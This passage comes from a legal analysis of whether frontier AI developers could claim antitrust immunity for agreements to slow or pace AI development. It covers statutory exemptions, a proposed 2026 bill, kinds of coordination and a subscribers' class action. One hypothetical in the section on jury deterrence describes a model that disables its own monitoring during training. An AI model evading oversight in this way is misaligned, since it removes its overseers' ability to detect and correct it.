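The NCRPA gives less protection but covers a wider range of work. Two developers that set up a joint laboratory to test models for dangerous capabilities could probably qualify. They would still have to defend the project as reasonable, but a court could not condemn it as illegal per se. If they had notified the enforcers in time, a plaintiff who won would recover actual damages rather than triple damages. Notification suits formal ventures, but Just Security points out that it rarely suits researchers who need to call a counterpart at another company about an urgent flaw.

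The 2004 amendment extended similar protection to standards bodies that work openly and by consensus. The engineering society in *Hydrolevel* could have used it to limit its liability to actual damages. But the amendment protects the standards body, not the companies taking part, so a developer that used a safety standard to harm a competitor could still owe triple damages.

The NCRPA also excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead explains. It generally excludes promises by the partners to stay out of other research. A joint laboratory could therefore qualify, but a side agreement to postpone each partner's next training run would not.

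Commerce's export certificates are even less suited to protecting agreements to pace AI development. The Secretary of Commerce issues them with the Attorney General's agreement, and only for conduct that does not substantially lessen competition inside the United States. Developers might get a certificate for negotiating together with a foreign buyer, but they could not get one for delaying a model that Americans are waiting to use.

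### What the exemptions imply about silence

These statutes make implied immunity harder to claim. Congress has attached a condition to almost every protection it has granted, such as a published finding, a notice, a certificate or a limit on what competitors may discuss. If a developer could get complete immunity because CAISI had tested its models, it would have no reason to go through section 708 or notify anyone under the NCRPA. A court would therefore hesitate to imply an immunity without such conditions.

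The inference is strongest when the exemption and the claim of implied immunity come from the same statute. In *Carnation Co. v. Pacific Westbound Conference* (1966), an exporter accused shipping lines of fixing freight rates under an agreement that the Federal Maritime Commission had never approved. The Shipping Act expressly exempted approved rate agreements from antitrust law. The Supreme Court allowed the antitrust suit, reasoning that this exemption implied that antitrust law applied to unapproved agreements.

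In Section 708(a), Congress made the same point explicitly about the DPA. It was also explicit in the statute on international energy emergencies, *42 USC 6272*, which makes its requirements the "sole procedures" for obtaining antitrust immunity for certain agreements. A developer that bases its claim on the DPA but has no approved agreement therefore fails the first question of the checklist, which Congress has answered in the text.

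The argument is weaker against a claim based on export law or NIST's AI statute, because section 708(a) limits only what the DPA does. Congress was thinking about hackers when it passed CISA 2015, and it is a stretch to say that it decided anything about testing frontier models, which barely existed then.

Congress also sometimes exempts conduct that was probably already legal. CISA 2015 followed the antitrust enforcers' 2014 statement on sharing cyber threat information, and Just Security acknowledges that the act may not have changed the legal boundaries much. An exemption written to reassure lawyers is poor evidence that everything outside it is illegal, and it does little to show whether another regulatory scheme conflicts with antitrust law.

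*Pan American World Airways v. United States* (1963) shows that an express exemption does not always rule out a broader one. The government accused Pan American and a shipping company of dividing up South American air routes with an airline they jointly owned. The aviation statute gave antitrust immunity to conduct that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved under certain sections, and the route division did not fall under those sections. The Supreme Court nevertheless ordered the case dismissed, because Congress had given the Board power over that type of arrangement. The decision is probably of little help to AI developers, because no agency has authority over an agreement to slow AI development comparable to the Board's authority over the division of routes.

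The existing exemptions should therefore be a reason for courts to reject an uncertain claim of implied immunity, but courts still need to ask what powers the agency has. If Congress created an agency with authority to approve training schedules, CISA 2015 would not prevent a court from implying immunity for the schedules the agency approved.

### The bill to exempt coordinated delays

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that would create the antitrust exemption current law lacks. The same day, Representative Bob Latta and eight colleagues introduced a House version, which went to the Judiciary Committee. Congress has not enacted either version.

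The bill would protect two kinds of conduct. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered AI security risk, much as they can share information about cyber threats under CISA 2015. They could also agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce such a risk. This second protection would cover many pacing agreements.

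The covered risks include theft or distillation of a model by China and certain other countries, help with biological or other weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of people's ability to control or shut down an AI system. They also include AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of those outcomes. Amodei gave AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason for pacing. The bill would cover this, his main concern, but only if the companies could tie it to one of the listed dangers.

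A company using the exemption would have to meet several conditions:

- It must prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial.
- If it receives information or assistance, it must use it only for AI security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses.
- Before starting a coordinated delay, the companies must give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.
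- The Attorney General can seek an injunction if the companies fail to prove their purpose, or if the delay is likely to increase AI security risks overall.

Just Security argues for the bill using the example of distillation. Several American developers each have some of the evidence of who is copying their models, such as account details and patterns of use. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that its members have talked cautiously about how to identify distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, have not discussed how to counter it. Limiting new models to trusted customers for a while might help, but only if every company with a comparable model did the same. The article also suggests that developers might want to agree to give the government more than 30 days with a model before release, since a company that did this alone could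 fall behind its rivals.

These are good reasons for letting some rivals coordinate. But the article's writers had helped develop the proposal and advised the sponsors, and they may be too confident in calling abuse "highly unlikely". Under Section 708, an agreement can't start until the Attorney General finds that it is necessary. Under the bill, companies would only have to send a notice and could begin their delay without waiting for an answer. The Justice Department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might not know why a model was late. The bill also sets no maximum length for a delay.

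The bill omits CISA 2015's ban on exchanging plans for future competition, presumably because companies cannot coordinate a delay without discussing their plans. It does bar price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but those prohibitions apply only to the provision on information and assistance. A court would have to rely on the purpose requirement to catch a delay that was really meant to protect profits.

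That requirement could also make the exemption less useful to honest companies. A developer that delays a costly training run saves money and may protect sales of its current model. Customers would argue that these benefits were a substantial part of the delay's purpose, and the company would have to produce internal documents to prove otherwise. The exemption might eventually protect the developer, but it would seldom end a case as early as the implied immunity in *Credit Suisse* did.

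In March, Felstead had suggested an exemption modeled on CISA 2015, which the bill resembles. Felstead's other suggestion was to let the NCRPA cover output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". This would protect developers less, since the NCRPA only guarantees review under the rule of reason and reduces damages. But it would safeguard customers with an end date and a public process, both of which the bill lacks.

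Plaintiffs could cite the bill today as a sign that no exemption exists. The summary from Senator Schiff's office (2026) supports that reading, stating that current law has "no equivalent protection" for sharing information about AI threats. But courts generally give little weight to bills that have not passed, and the opinion of a few legislators in 2026 cannot show what an earlier Congress meant. If the bill became law, its clause on private suits would matter more. The clause preserves the right to sue over any antitrust violation that the bill does not exempt, so a developer whose agreement fell outside the exemption would have trouble arguing that the same statute protected it by implication.

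### Licensing and compulsory testing

Other bills would regulate AI developers without granting an exemption, but they could still affect a claim of implied immunity if they gave an agency the power that NIST and BIS lack. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go furthest toward compulsory testing. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying them, and would fine companies that refused at least $1 million a day.

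The bill would make the voluntary arrangement at CAISI mandatory, and a developer could then point to an agency with authority over releases. But the duty would apply to each company separately, so the agency would still lack power over agreements between companies. The bill also does not appear to mention antitrust, so a court would apply the ordinary test for implied immunity.

Neither of the two bills to strengthen CAISI, the AI Security and Innovation Act and the Great American AI Act, appears to let the center approve joint conduct. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. The subcommittee would analyze how such technology affects national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill would also limit Title I orders to a declared national emergency, natural disaster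 or public health emergency, which would make a compulsory slowdown harder to order.

The speed limits that Amodei outlined in November would restrict the pace of development itself, but a company that obeyed a limit set by Congress would not need antitrust immunity. Immunity would matter if the statute told developers to agree on a limit and submit it to an agency. The agency would then have power over the agreement, and a court would have reason to think that an antitrust judgment could defeat Congress's purpose. None of the bills described here would create such a system, and a careful drafter would state the antitrust consequences explicitly.

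## Testing specific kinds of coordination

A claim of implied immunity depends on the exact agreement, because an agency can have power over one kind of coordination but not over a similar kind. The table applies the checklist to five arrangements that frontier developers might want, under the law as of early December 2026. Each row assumes that two or more competing developers have agreed to the conduct.

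| Coordination | Nearest federal power | Does the government use it? | Real conflict with Section 1? | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing dangerous-capability findings through CAISI | NIST's power to test models and support standards by agreement | Yes, for testing each developer's models | No, because each developer can report to CAISI alone | A law requiring developers to exchange findings through CAISI |
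| A common test that models must pass before release | NIST's support for voluntary standards and the NSA's voluntary review | Yes, but no developer has to take or pass a test | No, because each developer can adopt the test alone | A law letting an agency approve or reject rules that developers write together |
| A cap on training compute, or a joint pause | Section 708 of the DPA | Not for frontier AI | No | An approved section 708 agreement, which would give express protection |
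| A joint refusal to serve certain foreign customers | BIS export licensing | Yes for chips, but for models only in the Fable letter, which Commerce withdrew | Rarely, because each developer can refuse or seek a license alone | A license condition that companies can meet only by cooperating |
| Common terms demanded of the Defense Department | The department's power to choose suppliers and contract terms | Yes, constantly | No, and procurement rules require bidders to act independently | A lawful instruction from the department to negotiate together |

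None of the five kinds of coordination has implied immunity today. Coordination can be lawful without immunity, and sharing safety findings probably is. The joint refusal to serve foreign customers comes closest to conduct that an agency regulates.

### Sharing findings through CAISI

Suppose Anthropic discovers that its new model can guide an untrained person through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. It tells CAISI, which warns OpenAI and Google to check their own models. Neither Anthropic's report to a federal office nor OpenAI's response to the warning is an agreement between rivals. If the companies had agreed in advance to report such findings, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, because the reports would not limit what anyone sells.

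The risk comes from any commercial plans the reports also contain. In the Atlantic City casino case, guests alleged that competing hotels gave current, non-public data to a common vendor. CAISI could play a similar role if it passed on a developer's release date or the size of its next training run to other developers. Developers can avoid most of this risk by leaving such plans out, so they have little reason to claim immunity here.

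### A common test before release

Developers could agree to use the same testing method, to apply the same pass mark, or to withhold any model that fails. A common method is usually harmless and lets customers compare results. A common pass mark needs more justification, because the companies setting it may know which competitors' models would fail. An agreement to withhold failing models keeps products off the market, so plaintiffs would call it a limit on output.

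Antitrust specialists disagree about how well current law handles this kind of cooperation. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from enforcers would help. One suggested that a standard-setting organization could deal with safety under existing law. Another pointed to a history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". A third doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition, because of *Professional Engineers*.

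According to the complaint summarized in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-wide standards body in July 2026. The best precedent for giving such a body immunity would be the dealers' association in *NASD*, because the SEC had to approve changes to the association's rules. If Congress gave an agency the same power over an AI standards body, the body's members would have a good claim to immunity for any rules on releasing models that the agency approved. No agency can currently approve or strike down such rules.

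### A compute cap or a joint pause

A compute cap would limit the computing power that each developer may use, perhaps for a single training run or over a year. Plaintiffs would argue that this limits output, because compute is one of the main inputs to a more capable model. Subscribers made a related argument in a lawsuit filed in October 2025. According to *Antitrust Lawsuit Claims Microsoft Has Artificially Inflated ChatGPT Prices*, they allege that Microsoft used an exclusivity clause to restrict OpenAI's computing capacity, and so effectively capped ChatGPT's output and quality. The case is only partly comparable, because it concerns a supplier's contract with a company it also competes with rather than a cap that several developers adopt together.

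The developers could reply that they would still compete on algorithms, data and price, and that their models could improve without more compute. This is a serious argument under the rule of reason, particularly if the compute cap is temporary and responds to a specific danger. It doesn't help with immunity because it doesn't show that any agency has power over the agreement.

Informal federal requests would not solve the problem either. Suppose that after a serious incident, the chair of the Super Intelligence Force phones four chief executives and asks each to stop training for a month. Each can agree and stop. But if the four then hold their own call and agree on when everyone will restart, the chair did not ask for that agreement and has no power to approve it.

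### Refusing foreign customers together

Three developers might agree not to serve foreign companies they suspect of distilling their models. If BIS already prohibits those sales, the agreement adds little to the prohibition, and the customers would have trouble claiming damages for purchases the law forbade. If BIS allows the sales, the refusal is the developers' own policy. *Continental Ore* suggests that a government's general control over trade does not protect such a private agreement.

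The developers may have a better defense that does not depend on BIS. Under the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982, the Sherman Act does not apply to most export conduct unless it has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on commerce inside the United States, on imports, or on an American exporter's business. If the refusal harmed only customers abroad, it might therefore fall outside Section 1. Those customers could still sue under their own countries' competition laws.

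This answer is weaker if the developers also cut off foreign nationals living in the United States, as the Fable letter required Anthropic to do, because sales to those customers take place in the United States. An American company that uses the models to provide services abroad might also be able to sue over damage to its export business.

### Demanding common terms from the Pentagon

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to sell AI to the Defense Department unless its contracts prohibit fully autonomous weapons, they would be jointly refusing to deal with a customer. Under the *Trial Lawyers* case, such a refusal is not exempt from antitrust law even if it serves a good cause and the customer is the government. The Clayton Act also lets the United States sue for triple damages when an antitrust violation injures it as a buyer.

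The companies may write a joint letter asking Congress or the department for the same prohibition, because antitrust law generally protects petitioning. The lawyers in *Trial Lawyers* also claimed this protection, but they lost because they had stopped taking cases to get higher fees. Developers can therefore sign the letter as a group, but each should decide separately whether to sell.

The result might differ if the department had legal authority to ask the companies to negotiate a standard clause together, and did so. The companies would then have a claim to conduct-based immunity for that negotiation. The department is unlikely to ask while it insists on "any lawful use".

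### Whether several partial programs add up to pervasive regulation

A defendant might concede that no single program supports immunity but argue that the programs together amount to pervasive regulation. It would count export controls, CAISI's tests, the Fable suspension, the Pentagon's own testing, the White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force as parts of one system. AI has so many uses that no single agency is likely to supervise all of it, so a judge who looks only for an equivalent of the SEC might overlook the supervision that exists.

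*NASD* gives this argument some support, because the Supreme Court based immunity for one alleged conspiracy on the SEC's combined powers. But those powers all belonged to one agency and covered the association whose members had allegedly conspired. The AI programs have separate legal bases, and none gives an agency power over a pacing agreement.

Banking is a better comparison because several agencies shared the work of supervising it. *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) concerned a proposed merger between the second- and third-largest banks in Philadelphia. Federal officials examined banks' books, controlled new branches and limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits. One regulator, the Comptroller of the Currency, had approved the merger, but the Supreme Court held that antitrust law still applied. It reasoned that federal regulation was not "all-pervasive"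 just because officials watched banks closely to prevent unsound practices. Federal testing of AI is less complete than bank supervision. Like bank supervision, it is used to find dangerous practices, not to decide how much competition there should be.

The argument would also immunize too much conduct. If existing programs displaced Section 1 throughout the AI industry, OpenAI and Google could agree on the price of a chatbot subscription. A defendant that claimed immunity only for safety agreements would have to identify a federal power over those agreements, and none exists.

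The programs also have different aims, and several are meant to promote American AI, so it is hard to find a shared policy that a lawsuit over a pacing agreement would defeat.

Congress could make the combination matter by connecting the programs. For example, a statute could make CAISI's approval a condition of an export license and let CAISI approve testing plans that developers submit together. A court would then have to consider CAISI's and BIS's powers as one scheme. Congress has not connected the programs in this way, and a White House task force cannot do so by holding meetings.

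### Whether juries would deter useful safety work

The argument from *Credit Suisse* is about mistakes courts might make. Suppose a safety engineer at Google finds that a model has disabled its own monitoring during training, and she phones a counterpart at OpenAI. To show how serious the problem is, she says that Google has stopped the run and won't restart it before March. OpenAI may need that detail to judge the warning, but a plaintiff's lawyer could present her statement to a jury as an exchange of production plans.

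The jury might hear about the call years later, after the companies had fixed the problem, and have trouble picturing the danger even though the delay was easy to prove. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell engineers never to call a competitor. A missed warning could do much more harm than the poorly marketed share offering that Justice Breyer had in mind in *Credit Suisse*, so the case for protecting these conversations is in one respect stronger than it was there.

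A developer might also face damages in one court for slowing down with its rivals, and be ordered by another to stop developing or deploying new models because it had not slowed down. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California state court to order OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to stop developing or deploying new models. According to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, the groups claim that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's property.

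These are good reasons for Congress or the antitrust enforcers to protect safety conversations, but weaker reasons for a court to imply immunity. There are no rules like the SEC's for juries to misapply, so a judge would have to decide which conversations deserved immunity, and nobody would then supervise the companies that received it.

The two lawsuits over AI do not create the necessary conflict either. If the state court ordered every developer to stop, each could obey without making an agreement with the others. The order would also be based on state law, whereas implied immunity depends on a conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

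The companies would have to be careful if they settled the state case by promising one another to pause. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a settlement in which a drug company paid potential competitors to stay off the market could violate antitrust law, even though the settlement ended a lawsuit.

Courts have other ways to protect the engineer's call. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, which the Supreme Court decided four weeks before *Credit Suisse*, requires plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible before they can demand the defendants' internal documents. The rule of reason also lets a judge consider why companies exchanged information. These protections would not remove every risk. In the containerboard case, A&O Shearman notes, Judge Rowland rejected an argument that would have required the plaintiffs to plead "perfectly lockstep conduct". AI subscribers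 might also get past a motion to dismiss, even if the companies slowed down at different times and in different ways.

### The subscribers' class action

The federal lawsuit over pacing is *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, No. 3:26-cv-10693, filed on September 18, 2026, in the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that the four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent a nationwide class of subscribers. They make a single claim under Section 1 and ask for triple damages and an injunction.

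Most of the evidence in the complaint is public. The plaintiffs say Amodei proposed an agreement in his September 12 essay and that his rivals accepted it the same day. Musk posted "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. Two days later, Altman added that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

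According to Levine, the plaintiffs also allege coordination that was less public. In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Company representatives allegedly began meeting regularly in a working group that month. On September 15, OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed that the three companies had been working together for several weeks. SpaceXAI was not among them, so the case against it may depend more on Musk's post.

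The companies' most natural defense is that praising an essay is different from agreeing to a limit. The quoted statements do not specify a cap, a date or a model. Each company can take the step Altman accepted, admitting outside evaluators, on its own. The plaintiffs will probably rely on the July meetings to show that the September posts were part of a more definite agreement.

The plaintiffs also have to show that the agreement harmed them. They argue that subscribers pay partly for a steady stream of better models, so subscribers are overcharged if the price stays the same while the improvements slow down. The complaint calls this a "quality-adjusted overcharge". The plaintiffs concede that the effect has not yet appeared in the products, because the alleged agreement was only days old when they sued and models take months to develop. But they say the companies' incentives to invest and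 release models have already changed.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They argue instead that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This makes it harder for the companies to present the case as an attack on their right to petition.

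### SpaceXAI's attempt to leave the case

SpaceXAI asked the court to separate it from the other defendants and tried to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge. The subscribers opposed the request on October 27 (Koenig, 2026), and the judge denied it in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

Another judge in the same district had reached the opposite result in a copyright case that June. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Nvidia Sway Judge to Split Authors’ AI Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that Judge P. Casey Pitts split up a lawsuit against six AI and technology companies. He ruled that the companies' alleged use of the same library of pirated books was not enough to keep them in one case. The *Buist* plaintiffs allege that all four companies joined one agreement, which is a more natural reason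 to keep defendants in one case.

The November ruling addressed how the case against SpaceXAI should proceed, so it did not decide whether the alleged agreement existed or whether antitrust law applied to it. Arbitration would not make SpaceXAI immune either, because an arbitrator could still find that the company violated Section 1.

### Whether immunity could help the defendants in *Buist*

No public report shows any defendant claiming immunity or moving to dismiss by early December. The press has covered the case only briefly since September, so the docket could contain a motion that reporters have not mentioned. As of early October, the court had scheduled the first case conference for December 23 before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins.

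A company would normally raise implied immunity in a motion to dismiss, as the banks did in *Credit Suisse*. The judge would assume that the alleged agreement existed, so the company could argue immunity without admitting to the agreement. If the motion failed, the company could include immunity in its answer to the complaint and raise it again before trial. It would more often have to wait until that later stage to argue conduct-based immunity, because a judge might need evidence of what an official told the company to do.

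A company whose motion failed would probably have to wait until the end of the case to appeal. In *SolarCity v. Salt River Project* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California's federal courts, held that a power utility could not immediately appeal the denial of its claim that it was immune because a state had authorized its conduct. The same rule would probably apply to a developer claiming implied federal immunity, although the developer could ask for special permission to appeal an important legal question early.

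The immunity claim would be weak. The plaintiffs allege that the companies made their agreement on September 12, but the six companies did not sign the White House accord until September 29, and Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, so neither is evidence that federal supervision had displaced antitrust law when the alleged agreement began. CAISI's testing agreements and the June executive order were already in place, but they did not give any agency power over agreements about pace.

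The plaintiffs would certainly also quote Amodei's essay, which requests a waiver, as a sign that the companies had no immunity, though the request would not settle the question.

Later federal action could matter more to the injunction than to damages. An injunction would govern the companies' future conduct, so the judge would have to consider any exemption that Congress passed before the case ended. An exemption would protect past conduct only if Congress made it retroactive.

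### What a mistaken claim could cost: a hypothetical

Suppose a court finds that an unlawful pacing agreement affected 1,000,000 subscribers who each paid $20 a month for a year, and that slower improvement in the models reduced the value of their subscriptions by 5%. These figures are illustrative and do not come from *Buist*.

1. The subscribers paid 1,000,000 × $20 × 12 = $240 million.
2. They lost 5% of that, or $12 million.
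3. The Clayton Act triples the damages to $36 million.

Each subscriber would have lost $12 and would receive $36 before legal costs. Very few people would sue alone over that amount, so the plaintiffs need a judge to let them sue as a class. The small sum also helps explain why SpaceXAI might prefer arbitration, since companies' arbitration clauses often prohibit class claims.

The 5% loss would be the hardest figure to prove. An economist would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement, and the companies would blame any delay on technical problems or their own safety concerns. Once plaintiffs prove that a violation harmed them, courts accept a reasonable estimate of the amount, but not a guess. If the loss were 1%, the tripled damages would fall to $7.2 million. With ten million subscribers and a 5% loss, the tripled damages would be $360 million.

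The defendants would also have to pay the winning plaintiffs' reasonable legal fees. Their lawyers' sincere belief that the defendants were immune would not protect them from damages. Relying on immunity might also lead a company to neglect better protection. For example, developers running a joint safety laboratory could notify the enforcers under the NCRPA, which would limit a later award to actual damages and save them $24 million in this example. The NCRPA would not cover an agreement to limit output.

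### Why one company could owe everything

Companies that join an unlawful agreement are jointly and severally liable, so the plaintiffs can collect the whole award from any one of them, although they cannot collect it twice. In the example, suppose the smallest of four developers had 50,000 of the million subscribers. The tripled damages for its own customers would be $1.8 million, but it could have to pay the full $36 million.

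A company that pays antitrust damages also cannot sue the other participants for their shares, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that federal antitrust law gives it no right to contribution. Companies can agree in advance to divide a future judgment, but the plaintiffs can still collect all of it from one defendant.

Settlements increase the pressure on the remaining defendants. Courts subtract earlier settlements after tripling the damages, not before. If three of the developers settled for $3 million each, the fourth would still face $27 million. A company confident of its immunity might stay in the case while its competitors settled and end up owing most of the damages for an agreement in which it had played only a small part.

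A separate case for SpaceXAI would not necessarily have reduced the other companies' exposure. If they had joined the same unlawful agreement, plaintiffs could try to recover damages from them for Grok subscriptions as well as for subscriptions to their own products. A developer considering a pacing agreement should therefore base its damages estimate on all participants' sales.

A company can limit its liability for later harm by withdrawing from the agreement. To do so, it has to act against the agreement's purpose and make its withdrawal known to the other participants, or report the agreement to the authorities. Simply no longer attending meetings is usually not enough. If the agreement is criminal, the first company to confess under the Justice Department's leniency program and cooperate with the plaintiffs can limit its civil liability to actual damages on its own sales. The other members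 would still be liable for the rest of the tripled damages.
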